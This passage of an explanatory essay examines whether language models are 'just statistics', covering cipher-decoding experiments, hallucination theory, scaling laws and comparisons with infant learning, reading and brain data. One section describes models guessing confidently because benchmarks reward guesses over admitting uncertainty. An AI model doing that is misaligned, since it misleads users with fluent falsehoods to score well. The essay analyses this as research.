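| Decode a shift cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a sequence of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a shift cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |

Bayes' rule shows why probability might affect a task like this. For a right answer and one tempting wrong answer, it says that

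$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}.$$

The first ratio on the right measures how strongly the cipher favors the right answer. The second compares how common the two answers are as pieces of text. If a model decoded perfectly, the wrong answer could never have produced that cipher, so the first ratio would be infinite and the second wouldn't matter. But if the model decodes imperfectly, the cipher might favor the right answer by only 100 to 1. The right answer would then get a probability of 99 percent if both answers were equally common, but only 9 percent if the wrong one were a thousand times more common.

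In one case, McCoy and colleagues encoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" using a cipher with a shift of 12, and GPT-4 wrongly decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Its answer has the right number of words, the first four words have the right lengths, and "not" is in the right place. GPT-4 had evidently used some information from the encoded text and filled in the rest with fluent English.

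GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence whose letters had been shifted by 13 places, but not the same sentence with a shift of 12. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in Internet text. GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

These results show that GPT-4 used both the cipher and its expectations about text, so neither "it just predicts likely words" nor "it has learned the rule" is a good description of what it did. It would have done equally well on probable and improbable messages if it had reliably decoded them letter by letter. A model that ignored the cipher and wrote likely sentences would almost never have found the exact message, and certainly not for 13 percent of the improbable ones.

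The evidence is limited because McCoy and colleagues compared common and rare cases in existing text and did not change the training text. Rare cases may be harder for some reason other than rarity. With 26 letters, for instance, moving 13 places back gives the same result as moving 13 places forward, so a model can't get the direction wrong. Coincidences of this kind are unlikely to explain the pattern across so many different tasks, but a direct test would be to train two models on texts that differ only in how often they use, say, the numbers 29 and 30.

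In 2024 the same researchers tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to write out long reasoning before answering. It did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate on probable cases than on improbable ones, and it wrote less reasoning for the probable ones. Bayes' rule accounts for both the improvement and the remaining effect. Working through a cipher in small written steps strengthens the evidence for the right answer, so the prior probability of the text has less influence on the output.

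GPT-4's scores are now too old to show much about how well a current model decodes ciphers. The method also requires tasks on which a model makes some mistakes, so short ciphers can't be used to test a model that decodes them all correctly. The models that Zimmerman and colleagues tested in 2026 still did worse the less the correct output resembled English, but none of them was close to the frontier, so the size of the effect in the strongest models is still unknown. McCoy and colleagues set instruction tuning aside because pretraining was by far the longer stage, and they conjectured that pretraining did more to shape a model. That assumption was a reasonable starting point in 2023, but it is less safe now that developers get so much of their models' ability from reinforcement learning.

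### Facts that appear only once

Language models also state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

A common explanation of hallucination is that a statistical model is bound to make things up. In one sense this is obviously true, because a model that gives every string some probability will sometimes produce a false one, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. But this could happen as rarely as once in a trillion answers. *Innovation* (2026), which extends their work, separates whether a model must hallucinate from how often it does. Kalai and Vempala's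 main achievement was to tie the rate to something one can count in the training text.

Suppose a training text has ten statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two come from the obituaries of two people whom the text never mentions again. So 20 percent of the statements are the only one about their subject, a proportion that Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate. If we remove one of the ten at random, there is a 20 percent chance that it was the only statement about that person and that the remaining nine contain no trace of the birthday. A new statement from the same kind of source is in much the same position as the removed one, so we should expect about 20 percent of new statements to concern people missing from the training text. This method goes back to Alan Turing.

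Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a missing one from the others. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, about 20 percent of their questions will concern someone whose birthday is not in that text. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so the expected error rate is close to 20 percent even if the model remembers every birthday in the text.

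In this result, the number of facts a model encountered once indicates how many other facts the text left out. The model may well remember the facts it encountered once.

The model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". It doesn't because pretraining rewards it for matching its training text, and obituaries usually give a date of birth rather than saying it is unknown. Kalai and colleagues' argument requires only a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster meets a similar standard if her forecasts average 30 percent in a place where it rains on 30 percent of days. For the model, the condition is that the total probability it gives to a certain group of statements matches how often they occur in real text. If the total were too low, raising all those probabilities together would reduce the loss, so pretraining tends to correct the mismatch. A pretrained model that said "I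 don't know" about every unfamiliar name would be more honest but badly calibrated as a model of obituaries.

Their theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples and δ is the error in calibration. With a singleton rate of 20 percent, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 18 percent. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.9 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method can keep its errors down to roughly the singleton rate, so the minimum is close to the best that a calibrated model can do.

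### Writing a truth and recognizing one

Kalai and colleagues derive the theorem from the more general result that a model which can't distinguish true statements from false ones will also generate false ones. Their argument uses a test in which half the items are true statements from the source of the training text and half are errors chosen at random from all M plausible errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/M.

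The judge may accept some errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/M, so the share of errors that the judge accepts can't exceed the total probability the model gives them. The judge may also reject some true statements. If the model is calibrated, it gives rejected statements as a whole about the same total probability as the real text does. The rejected truths can account for only a little of that total, because each has a probability of 1/M or less. The model must be giving the rest to rejected errors. Adding the two parts gives

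$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times (\text{the judge's failure rate}) - \frac{V}{M} - \delta,$$

where V is the number of possible true statements. The factor of 2 is there because each kind of item makes up half the test. For birthdays that never appeared in training, the judge does no better than a coin toss. Its failure rate is about one half, so nearly all the model's statements about them are false.

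The theorem about birthdays assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the same source as the questions, that the training text contains no errors, and that there is only one way to write each fact. Real text contains mistakes and states facts in many ways, but Kalai and colleagues expect both departures to raise the error rate, so the lower bound should still hold. The assumption that the facts are arbitrary is more restrictive. One can often guess a person's native language from her name, and for facts like that a model could do much better than the singleton rate suggests.

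Unlike "it's just statistics", the theory relies on a specific quantity, the singleton rate, and implies that errors should fall if the missing birthdays were added to the text. It also fits the observation that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. The theory doesn't need either of two popular explanations, bad training data and word-by-word generation. Errors would arise even from perfect data, though bad data can make matters worse. The proof applies to any method of fitting probabilities to whole texts, so it doesn't depend on transformers or on next-token prediction, which some people blame because a model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with some date. Kalai and colleagues remark that, from a statistical point of view, the autocomplete description matters no more than the fact that people also produce one word at a time.

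The theory is also useful because it doesn't cover every error. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is 1, which can be worked out from the spelling, unlike an arbitrary fact such as a birthday. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and gets the right answer. More text about birthdays would reduce errors about birthdays, but fixing the counting error required a better procedure. Someone who attributes both errors to statistics has no reason to expect them to need different remedies.

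### Why models still guess after post-training

A finished product can hallucinate less often than the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates: it answers a fixed list of questions from stored answers, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training can move a language model towards this behaviour, because the model no longer has to match the text it learned from.

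Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of guessing largely on how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way. Under this scoring, a model that is 10 percent sure of an answer gets an average of 0.1 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than t sure. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure would then lose one point on average by answering, and one that is 95 percent sure would gain half a point.

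Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark that does penalize wrong answers, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, runs it on new models and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, this is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}.$$

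The name "hallucination rate" can mislead, because the rate leaves out the questions that a model gets right. It measures how often the model guesses wrongly, rather than declining to answer, on the rest. Suppose one model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the other five wrongly. Its hallucination rate is 100 percent. Another answers 60 correctly and four wrongly, and declines the other 36. Its rate is 10 percent, although it makes almost as many false statements as the first.

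Leading models differ widely in this respect. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning. Artificial Analysis also lists a rate of 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

Knowing more doesn't seem to make a model guess less. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable got 79 percent right and had a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the firm's description suggests, Fable answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had one of the lowest rates of guessing, 8 percent.

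The singleton rate can't explain this spread. It indicates how many facts a model is missing, whereas the hallucination rate measures how often the model guesses when it is missing one. Differences in post-training are the obvious candidate for explaining the differences between companies, and Kalai and colleagues' account of grading may explain why a company might end up with a model that guesses. But the benchmark doesn't record the rewards each company used, so it doesn't test that account directly. A statistical explanation of a finished model has to include the statistics of the rewards as well as those of the text.

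### Forecasting the loss

Developers have an even more general statistical explanation for how well a model predicts text. They train a series of small models, measure the loss of each, and fit a curve called a scaling law. A common form is

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where N is now the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that the developers fit to their measurements. If α were 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters would halve the second term. The developers can then forecast the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

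The formula doesn't refer to grammar, world models or word counts. A network can even change its method without a visible change in its loss. For example, Nanda and colleagues' addition network gradually switched from memorizing answers to computing them using rotations around a circle, while its ordinary scores hardly moved. The formula could still turn out to be wrong, since the larger model's loss might not fall on the predicted curve.

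In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes pretraining as building a better compressor, or equivalently a better predictor. The equivalence is exact in information theory. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p, so the word "sun" takes 5.6 bits at probability 0.02 and 0.3 bits at 0.8. Pachocki thinks most other AI techniques *harness* intelligence that comes from pretraining.

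In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. All 13 were measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI kept out of the training data. They fitted two straight lines to the average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token used to grow by about 2 percent a year and now grows by about 17 percent a year.

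A sharp break in the graph by Cotra and colleagues can be consistent with the scaling laws, because the graph plots loss against release date, while a scaling law relates loss to model size and the amount of data. Under the formula above, each further tenfold increase in parameters or data lowers the loss by less than the one before. But if a company suddenly trains much larger models, loss can still fall faster over time while the models stay exactly on the scaling curve.

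gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, gives an explanation along these lines. It says that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026 it brought two years of accumulated research together in a model known as Spud, and then expanded quickly using computing power it hadn't been able to exploit before. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim that it is certainly true. It is plausible, since the timing fits, but it relies partly on outside estimates of how long OpenAI's training runs take.

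Telling which explanation is right requires knowing how much computing power and data went into each model. If the new models lie on the old curve, the loss fell mainly because OpenAI used more computing power and data, and if they lie below it, the loss fell because its training methods improved. Neither explanation describes how the new models predict code.

Loss also only partly predicts what a finished model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can predict a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so a forecast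 based on pretraining loss alone would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

### One explanation, many algorithms

All these explanations belong to Marr's computational level. They start from what training rewards and what the data contain, and they hold for many different procedures. Kalai and colleagues' theorem applies to any algorithm that learns from N examples. An n-gram model and a transformer trained on the same obituaries would have the same minimum error rate if both were calibrated. Ku and colleagues compare this to flight, where the same principles of aerodynamics constrain every bird, though species flap and soar differently.

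This generality makes the explanations useful to someone who has no access to a model's internals, or who wants to predict the behavior of a model that nobody has built yet. It also means that a deflationist can't use the explanations' success as evidence for the surface-statistics claim, because a correct forecast of the loss fits both the view that the model counts words and the view that it has learned a grammar.

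McCoy and colleagues' results are a partial exception, since they rule out a flawless letter-by-letter decoder, but they are still consistent with several procedures. GPT-4 might have decoded some of the letters and filled the gaps with likely words, or it might have produced several likely sentences and kept the one that best matched the cipher. Both procedures would favor probable messages, and telling them apart would require a closer study of the errors or an intervention inside the model.

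Predictions at the computational level can be most informative about the algorithm when they fail. An ideal statistical reasoner would give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1, and would obey the other rules that connect the probabilities of related events. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's stated probabilities systematically break such rules. The ideal solution can't explain these violations, so researchers have to look for their cause in the steps GPT-4 takes to reach an answer.

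## Evidence from people and brains: does the same label fit?

People's probability judgments break such rules too. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Few conclude from this that people can't reason. Some defenders of language models ask for the same fairness, because they think the label "just statistics" fits human brains about as well.

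### The parity argument

Their argument goes like this:

1. Human brains are statistical systems.
2. People understand language.
3. Therefore a statistical system can understand language.
4. Therefore calling a language model "statistical" doesn't, on its own, show that it fails to understand.

This goes further than pointing out the redescription fallacy, because it gives a counterexample to the critics' unstated assumption that no statistical system can understand.

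It doesn't follow that language models understand, or that they work as people do. Brains and stones are both made of atoms. Brains show that a thing made of atoms can understand, but that is no reason to think that stones do.

The first premise also has to be true in the critic's sense of "statistical". If she means that a system learns from regularities in its input, the premise is easy to support. If she means that the system learned by predicting the next word, the premise is much harder to support, because nobody knows whether brains learn that way. If she means that the system uses only surface statistics, a defender would have to show that people use nothing else either, which few defenders believe.

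### Two minutes of nonsense words

Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so a baby who hears "pretty baby" has to discover that "pretty" is a unit and "tyba" isn't. One clue is that "ty" often follows "pre", while many different syllables can follow "ty". In *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) tested whether babies can find words from this clue alone.

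A speech synthesizer played 24 babies a two-minute stream of four made-up words, including "bidaku", "padoti" and "golabu", in random order. It spoke in a monotone, with no pauses or stress. The clue was the transitional probability from one syllable to the next:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{\text{number of times } Y \text{ follows } X}{\text{number of times } X \text{ occurs}}.$$

This is the n-gram formula with one syllable of context. Inside a word the probability was always 1, since only "da" followed "bi". At the end of a word it dropped to about one third, because any of the other three words could come next.

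The researchers then repeated a single three-syllable item for as long as the baby kept looking at a blinking light. Babies often listen longer to something new. The babies in this test listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to the words and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in orders that had never occurred. Another 24 babies took a harder test with "part-words", which join the end of one word to the start of the next. In the first stream, "kupado" would be a part-word. These babies listened for an average of 6.77 seconds to words and 7.60 seconds to part-words, although both had occurred in the stream they heard.

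The babies might simply have noticed which strings were common. If each of the four words occurred 45 times, a part-word like "kupado" would occur only about 15 times, when "padoti" followed "bidaku". A follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* (Aslin, Saffran and Newport, 1998), matched the words and part-words for frequency, so that only their transitional probabilities differed. The babies still distinguished them.

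A count of which syllables follow which is a good description of the information the babies used in this task. This surface-statistics claim fits the babies about as well as it fitted the transformers that Akyürek and colleagues trained on small artificial languages. People don't conclude from this that the babies will never understand a sentence.

The likeness has limits. Kirkham and colleagues (2002) note that babies learn sequences of tones in the same way, and that adult cotton-top tamarins, a species of monkey, succeeded with the same speech sounds as the babies. Tamarins never learn a language, so learning one must take more than tracking syllables.

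Babies also generalize beyond what they have heard. In a 1999 experiment by Gary Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-olds listened to strings such as "ga ti ga". They could then tell new strings with the same pattern, such as "wo fe wo", from strings with a different one, such as "wo fe fe". None of the test syllables had occurred before, so a table of which syllables had followed which would not have helped.

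"Statistical learning" is a good name for an ability, but it leaves most of the mechanism unexplained. *Statistical learning beyond words in human neonates* describes it as a way to extract regular patterns without prior knowledge. Aslin and Saffran (2025) are more cautious in *Statistical learning*, a review of thirty years of this research. They point out that a learner could compute infinitely many statistics from the same input, so inborn biases or existing knowledge must narrow the choice. For example, a baby who has learned some words can start to track sequences of words instead of syllables. They add that learners generalize more broadly after many different examples of a pattern than after a few. Researchers have found signs of statistical learning in so many brain regions that Aslin and Saffran doubt it is a separate module.

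### Surprisal and reading times

Adults are sensitive to probability when they read. Psychologists measure this with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context, which is also the loss on a token in pretraining. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, the difficulty of a word w in a context c is proportional to its surprisal:

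$$\text{difficulty}(w) \propto -\log P(w \mid c).$$

In one collection of sentence completions, people finished the sentence "The baby's face puckered when she ate something". The most common answer was "sour", and a few people wrote "slimy". If "sour" had a probability of 1/2 and "slimy" one of 1/64, their surprisals would be 1 bit and 6 bits.

If reading time depends on the logarithm of a word's probability, each halving of that probability should add the same amount of time, whether it goes from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.02 to 0.01. If reading time instead rose in a straight line as probability fell, the first drop would add forty times as much time as the second. Large studies with language models support the logarithmic relationship, but other researchers have found a linear one or a mixture of the two, as Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) report in *surprisal is Not a Theory*.

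On any of these views, people find improbable words harder. This supports the parity argument's first premise in the weak sense that human reading is sensitive to word probabilities. It doesn't show that readers calculate them. *Across the Levels of Analysis* (Nair and Phillips, 2026), another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, stresses this difference. In a language model, a word's predictability has an effect only through probabilistic inference. But a person might read "sour" quickly because "puckered" has already brought sour tastes to mind, without weighing it against any alternatives.

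They also list findings that surprisal doesn't explain well. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers first take "raced" as the main verb and have to start again at "fell". A large test in 2024 found no evidence that surprisal explains how hard this sort of reanalysis is. Language models are also poor at capturing how people respond when a sentence swaps who did what to whom, as in "the customer that the waitress served" and "the waitress that the customer served". The two phrases contain the same words, and Nair and Phillips think the models' probabilities don't separate associations between words from expectations about what comes next.

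Nair and Phillips see using surprisal to explain sentence difficulty as partly a repeat of the 1960s, when psychologists hoped to predict the difficulty of a sentence from the number of grammatical transformations needed to derive it. Psychologists gave up that theory as they found more exceptions, and turned to the steps of comprehension. Nair and Phillips accept that surprisal is useful as a component in a theory of those steps, but think it can't replace the theory.

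Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object that many researchers treat language models as interchangeable when using them to obtain surprisal. The paper compares three small models, GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, on 3,085 sentences that people had completed. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia were strongly correlated (0.92). But the three models differed greatly when the researchers applied each model's output step to its earlier layers to see what those layers favored. Pythia's early layers favored strings of brackets and punctuation, GPT-2's layers favored real words almost throughout, and RoBERTa's middle layers favored fragments of words.

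This is weaker evidence of different algorithms than it may seem. A layer can hold the right information in a form the output step can't use, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues partly attribute Pythia's odd early guesses to its separate input and output tables for words. They are still right that nearly identical surprisals don't guarantee identical steps. If that is true of two transformers, a good fit between a transformer's surprisals and human reading times can hardly show what steps a brain takes.

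They also report that one of the most popular collections of reading times turned out in 2025 to have its data accidentally shifted by one word, so researchers had been comparing the surprisal of one word with the reading time of its neighbor. More than 120 papers had cited the collection. Readers often slow down just after a hard word, which may be why so many analyses still worked. But if a measure fits well even when matched to the wrong word, its fit isn't a very precise test of a theory about what readers do at each word.

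### Predicting brain activity

A more direct comparison uses brain recordings. Researchers record the brain activity of people listening to a story, run the same story through a language model, and save the model's activations for each word. For each place in the brain, they find the weighted sum of activations that best matches the recorded activity during part of the story, then test those weights on the rest. This method is much like training a linear probe, except that the target is a brain signal instead of a part of speech.

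Such predictions work surprisingly well. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared dozens of language models and found that the better a model was at predicting the next word, the better its activations predicted brain responses. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the brains of patients listening to a podcast for *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022). They could predict something about a word from brain activity *before* the word began, and argued that brains, like language models, continually predict the next word.

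Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, confirmed the basic match between language-model activations and brain activity in scans of 304 people. The match improved when they added information about words further ahead to the activations. They think brains predict over several timescales at once, so even on their account, "next-word predictor" doesn't quite fit a brain.

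Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offer a different explanation of the match. A model has to learn many features of language, such as parts of speech and topics, to predict text well. A brain needs many of the same features for whatever it does with language, so the two could match even if the brain isn't predicting words. If shared prediction were the reason for the match, the layers of a model that best predict upcoming words should also fit the brain best. Antonello and Huth found that these layers fit it worse than other layers. Other studies have repeatedly found the best fit in the middle layers.

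The evidence from brain activity before a word begins also has an alternative explanation, which Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2025) set out. Neighboring words in natural speech are related. Because "butter" often follows "peanut", a researcher could use a listener's brain activity from processing "peanut" to predict "butter" with some success, even if the listener expected nothing. In a commentary on this work, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) concludes that the apparent signs of prediction may come from the statistics of language itself. People may still predict words, as many other experiments suggest, but this evidence no longer shows that they do.

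How human-like a model seems also depends on the measure. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* found that larger models match the brain better. But small models such as GPT-2 tend to fit reading times best, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues suggest that larger ones pick up statistics that human readers can't track.

### Everyday reasoning in people and models

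Critics often point out that a language model can solve one version of a problem and fail another with the same structure. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested whether people do this too. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short stories with a blank and two possible answers. In one story, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader must choose whether it is now north or south of Ali. The painting is still north, because turning around changes only the direction Ali faces.

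People were right 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The table shows four of the eleven kinds of problem. The last column shows the average difference between the scores that Gemma-4-12b, a small Google model, gave the right and wrong answers. A negative number means the model leaned towards the wrong answer.

| Problem | People correct | Gemma's score difference |
|---|---|---|
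| Ali pours water into an empty cup. Is the cup wet or dry? | 92% | 15.7 |
| An empty glass is on the table and Ali fills the sink. Is the glass wet or dry? | 79% | 2.7 |
| Chicago is north of Ali, who turns around. Is it now north or south? | 64% | −2.5 |
| A box is east of Ali, who turns around. Is it now east or west? | 58% | −7.3 |

Each kind of problem came in two formats, one with a question about the outcome and one with a question about the cause. Across the 22 combinations of problem and format, Gemma-4-12b's scores correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. That is high, but Studdiford and Lupyan picked out this model because it fitted the human data best, and averaging over whole categories leaves out a lot of disagreement about single items. In a second set of stories that differed only in an irrelevant object, the correlation was 0.40.

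Gemma-4-12b got only 61 percent right. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent and GPT-5.2 got 87 percent, both well above the human average. These two were less like people because they avoided mistakes that people often make. Neither is among the strongest models now. If the trend continues, only weaker models will make errors that resemble people's.

Inattention alone doesn't explain the human errors. When Studdiford and Lupyan repeated questions to a second group, people tended to make the same mistakes and defended them in writing. Some of these mistakes look reasonable, though. In one story, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Most people (79 percent) correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When the story had stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1 percent said that it gets colder. Readers will assume that Ali means to heat the stew, since there would be little reason to mention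 the stove otherwise. They are inferring what the storyteller meant, and needn't be failing to model how stoves work. The mistakes about the painting story are harder to explain this way.

To find out what made the models respond as people do, Studdiford and Lupyan intervened on attention heads, which run in parallel within each layer and which the paper often calls neurons. They changed each story in two ways, either replacing a relation, such as "north" with "south", which changes the right answer, or replacing an object, such as "painting" with "mountain", which doesn't. They then patched each head's activations from a changed story into the original story and measured the effect on the answer. They classed a head as abstraction-sensitive if patching it had more effect when the relation changed, and as content-sensitive if it had more effect when the object changed.

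Both kinds of head helped predict which problems people would find hard, but the content-sensitive heads were better predictors. In the main test, setting the content-sensitive heads to zero quickly reduced the correlation between Gemma and people. Setting the abstraction-sensitive heads to zero reduced it less than removing random heads did. The pattern also held when they analyzed the 15 models together. They conclude that the models contain abstract representations, but that pattern matching makes the models' answers human-like.

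The result is partly built into the method. Only the object changes in the second set of stories, so a head that ignores objects can't predict why people do better with one object than another. In the ablations, the content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt everything that comes later, and removing them also hurt the models' accuracy more. The random heads came from all layers, so they don't control for these differences. Yavuz showed, with questions about capital cities, that setting a component to zero can have an effect even if the component doesn't carry the expected information. Patching in activations from other stories would have been a better final test.

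Still, these experiments are good evidence that content affects the models' answers where, logically, it shouldn't. Studdiford and Lupyan use "pattern matching" to mean responding to the whole situation, drawing on knowledge at several levels of abstraction. This is different from relying on surface statistics. The models' answers continued to predict people's answers after the researchers controlled for the frequency of three-word sequences and for GPT-2's surprisal.

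For people, there was no intervention at all. Nobody removed a content-sensitive part of a participant's brain, or even recorded from one. The paper's subtitle refers to "Shared Mechanisms", but the mechanism on the human side is an inference from similar errors, which is the kind of inference that Resnik warned against with his aliens. People might reach the same wrong answers by running a good model of the situation too hastily, or by reading more into the story than it says. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that people can step back and notice such an error, so they don't deny that people have abstract models. (The paper is also careless with some numbers. Its methods section gives 25 models and 49 retested people, where the main text gives 46 and 70.)

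The human data do support judging errors by the same standard in models and people. A critic who says that a model can't be reasoning because it does better on a problem about Chicago than on one about a painting would have to say the same of most people.

### The mind as a Bayesian machine

Psychologists have had a similar dispute, but in theirs the statistical description was meant as praise. Bayesian cognitive science explains perception, learning and judgment as inference by Bayes' rule, in which people combine what they already believe with new evidence. Its defenders usually place these explanations at Marr's computational level. *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* (Love, 2015) quotes the psychologist John Anderson, who wrote in 1991 that "All mechanistic proposals which implement the same rational prescription are the same".

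Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, objected that this neglects mechanism. As Love later summarized their case, a theorist who looks only at the environment and the ideal solution ignores evidence from reaction times, brain imaging and child development. Rationality also becomes an assumption that no result can overturn, because if people don't behave as the model predicts, the theorist can change the assumed goal or environment until the model fits.

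Suppose a woman sees a coin land heads nine times in a row and bets on tails. Her bet is a good one if she believed beforehand that someone was rigging the tosses to come out even, though it looks irrational. *Is everyone Bayes? (2011)*, a commentary on Jones and Love, sketches a proof that all behavior is consistent with Bayesian rationality if there are no limits on prior beliefs, on how people interpret evidence or on what they value. Without such limits, calling her Bayesian would explain as little as saying "it's just statistics" about both a right answer and a wrong one.

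The defenders replied that nobody held the view under attack. Chater, Goodman and colleagues, in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, wrote that Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms, representations and eventually neural circuits. Some do make claims about mechanism. Gopnik, in *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, proposed that children have causal models of the world and learn them partly by Bayesian inference. This claim is stronger than saying that children's conclusions roughly match Bayes' rule, and it needs evidence about how children reach those conclusions.

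Love gives an example of such evidence from adults. He and his colleagues fitted a model to the choices of people who were learning to sort items by a rule with exceptions. On each trial, the model computes how familiar an item is and then, after feedback, how large an error it has to correct. In brain scans, activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, rose and fell with familiarity at the start of a trial and with the size of the error at the end. This evidence is only correlational, but it tests the intermediate steps of a proposed mechanism, and Studdiford and Lupyan had no comparable evidence for their human participants.

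Critics of Bayesian descriptions complained that they left out how people think. Neither side in this dispute thought that such descriptions, if true, would show that people don't really think. Any reason for using "statistical" to belittle a machine but "Bayesian" to praise a mind has to come from something other than the mathematics.

### The differences that critics stress

Children learn from far less language than language models do. Aslin and Saffran put fluent speech at three to four syllables a second. A child who heard four syllables a second, day and night, would hear about 126 million a year. Even if each syllable counted as a token, she would need almost 80,000 years to hear a training text of ten trillion tokens.

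This is strong evidence about how models learn, but much weaker evidence about what they do once trained. Futrell and Mahowald add that linguists often work with small models, which can be trained on an amount of text closer to a child's input, using about 36 cents' worth of electricity. If such models never learned certain structures, that would support the critics. Some commentators note that a child's input, though smaller, is richer than text.

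That richness includes other people. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues reported in 2003 that American babies learned to distinguish sounds of Mandarin from live speakers, but not from recordings of the same speakers. The recordings contained the same kinds of regularities in sound, so the babies needed something besides the statistics. This result is slightly at odds with the finding that babies learned "bidaku" from a synthesizer. Perhaps company matters more for some kinds of learning than for others, or makes babies pay attention.

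Futrell and Mahowald concede that there is "something off" about learning only from which words occur together, without any goals in communicating. They think newer systems, which process images and carry out tasks for users, will narrow the gap, and they warn against treating present limits as permanent. In 1988 Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticized an early neural network that formed English past tenses, partly because it encoded sounds in a strange way. The criticism was fair, but later researchers dropped that encoding. Present models still have the gap, though, and it matters most to people who, like Bender, think that meaning depends on what speakers intend and share.

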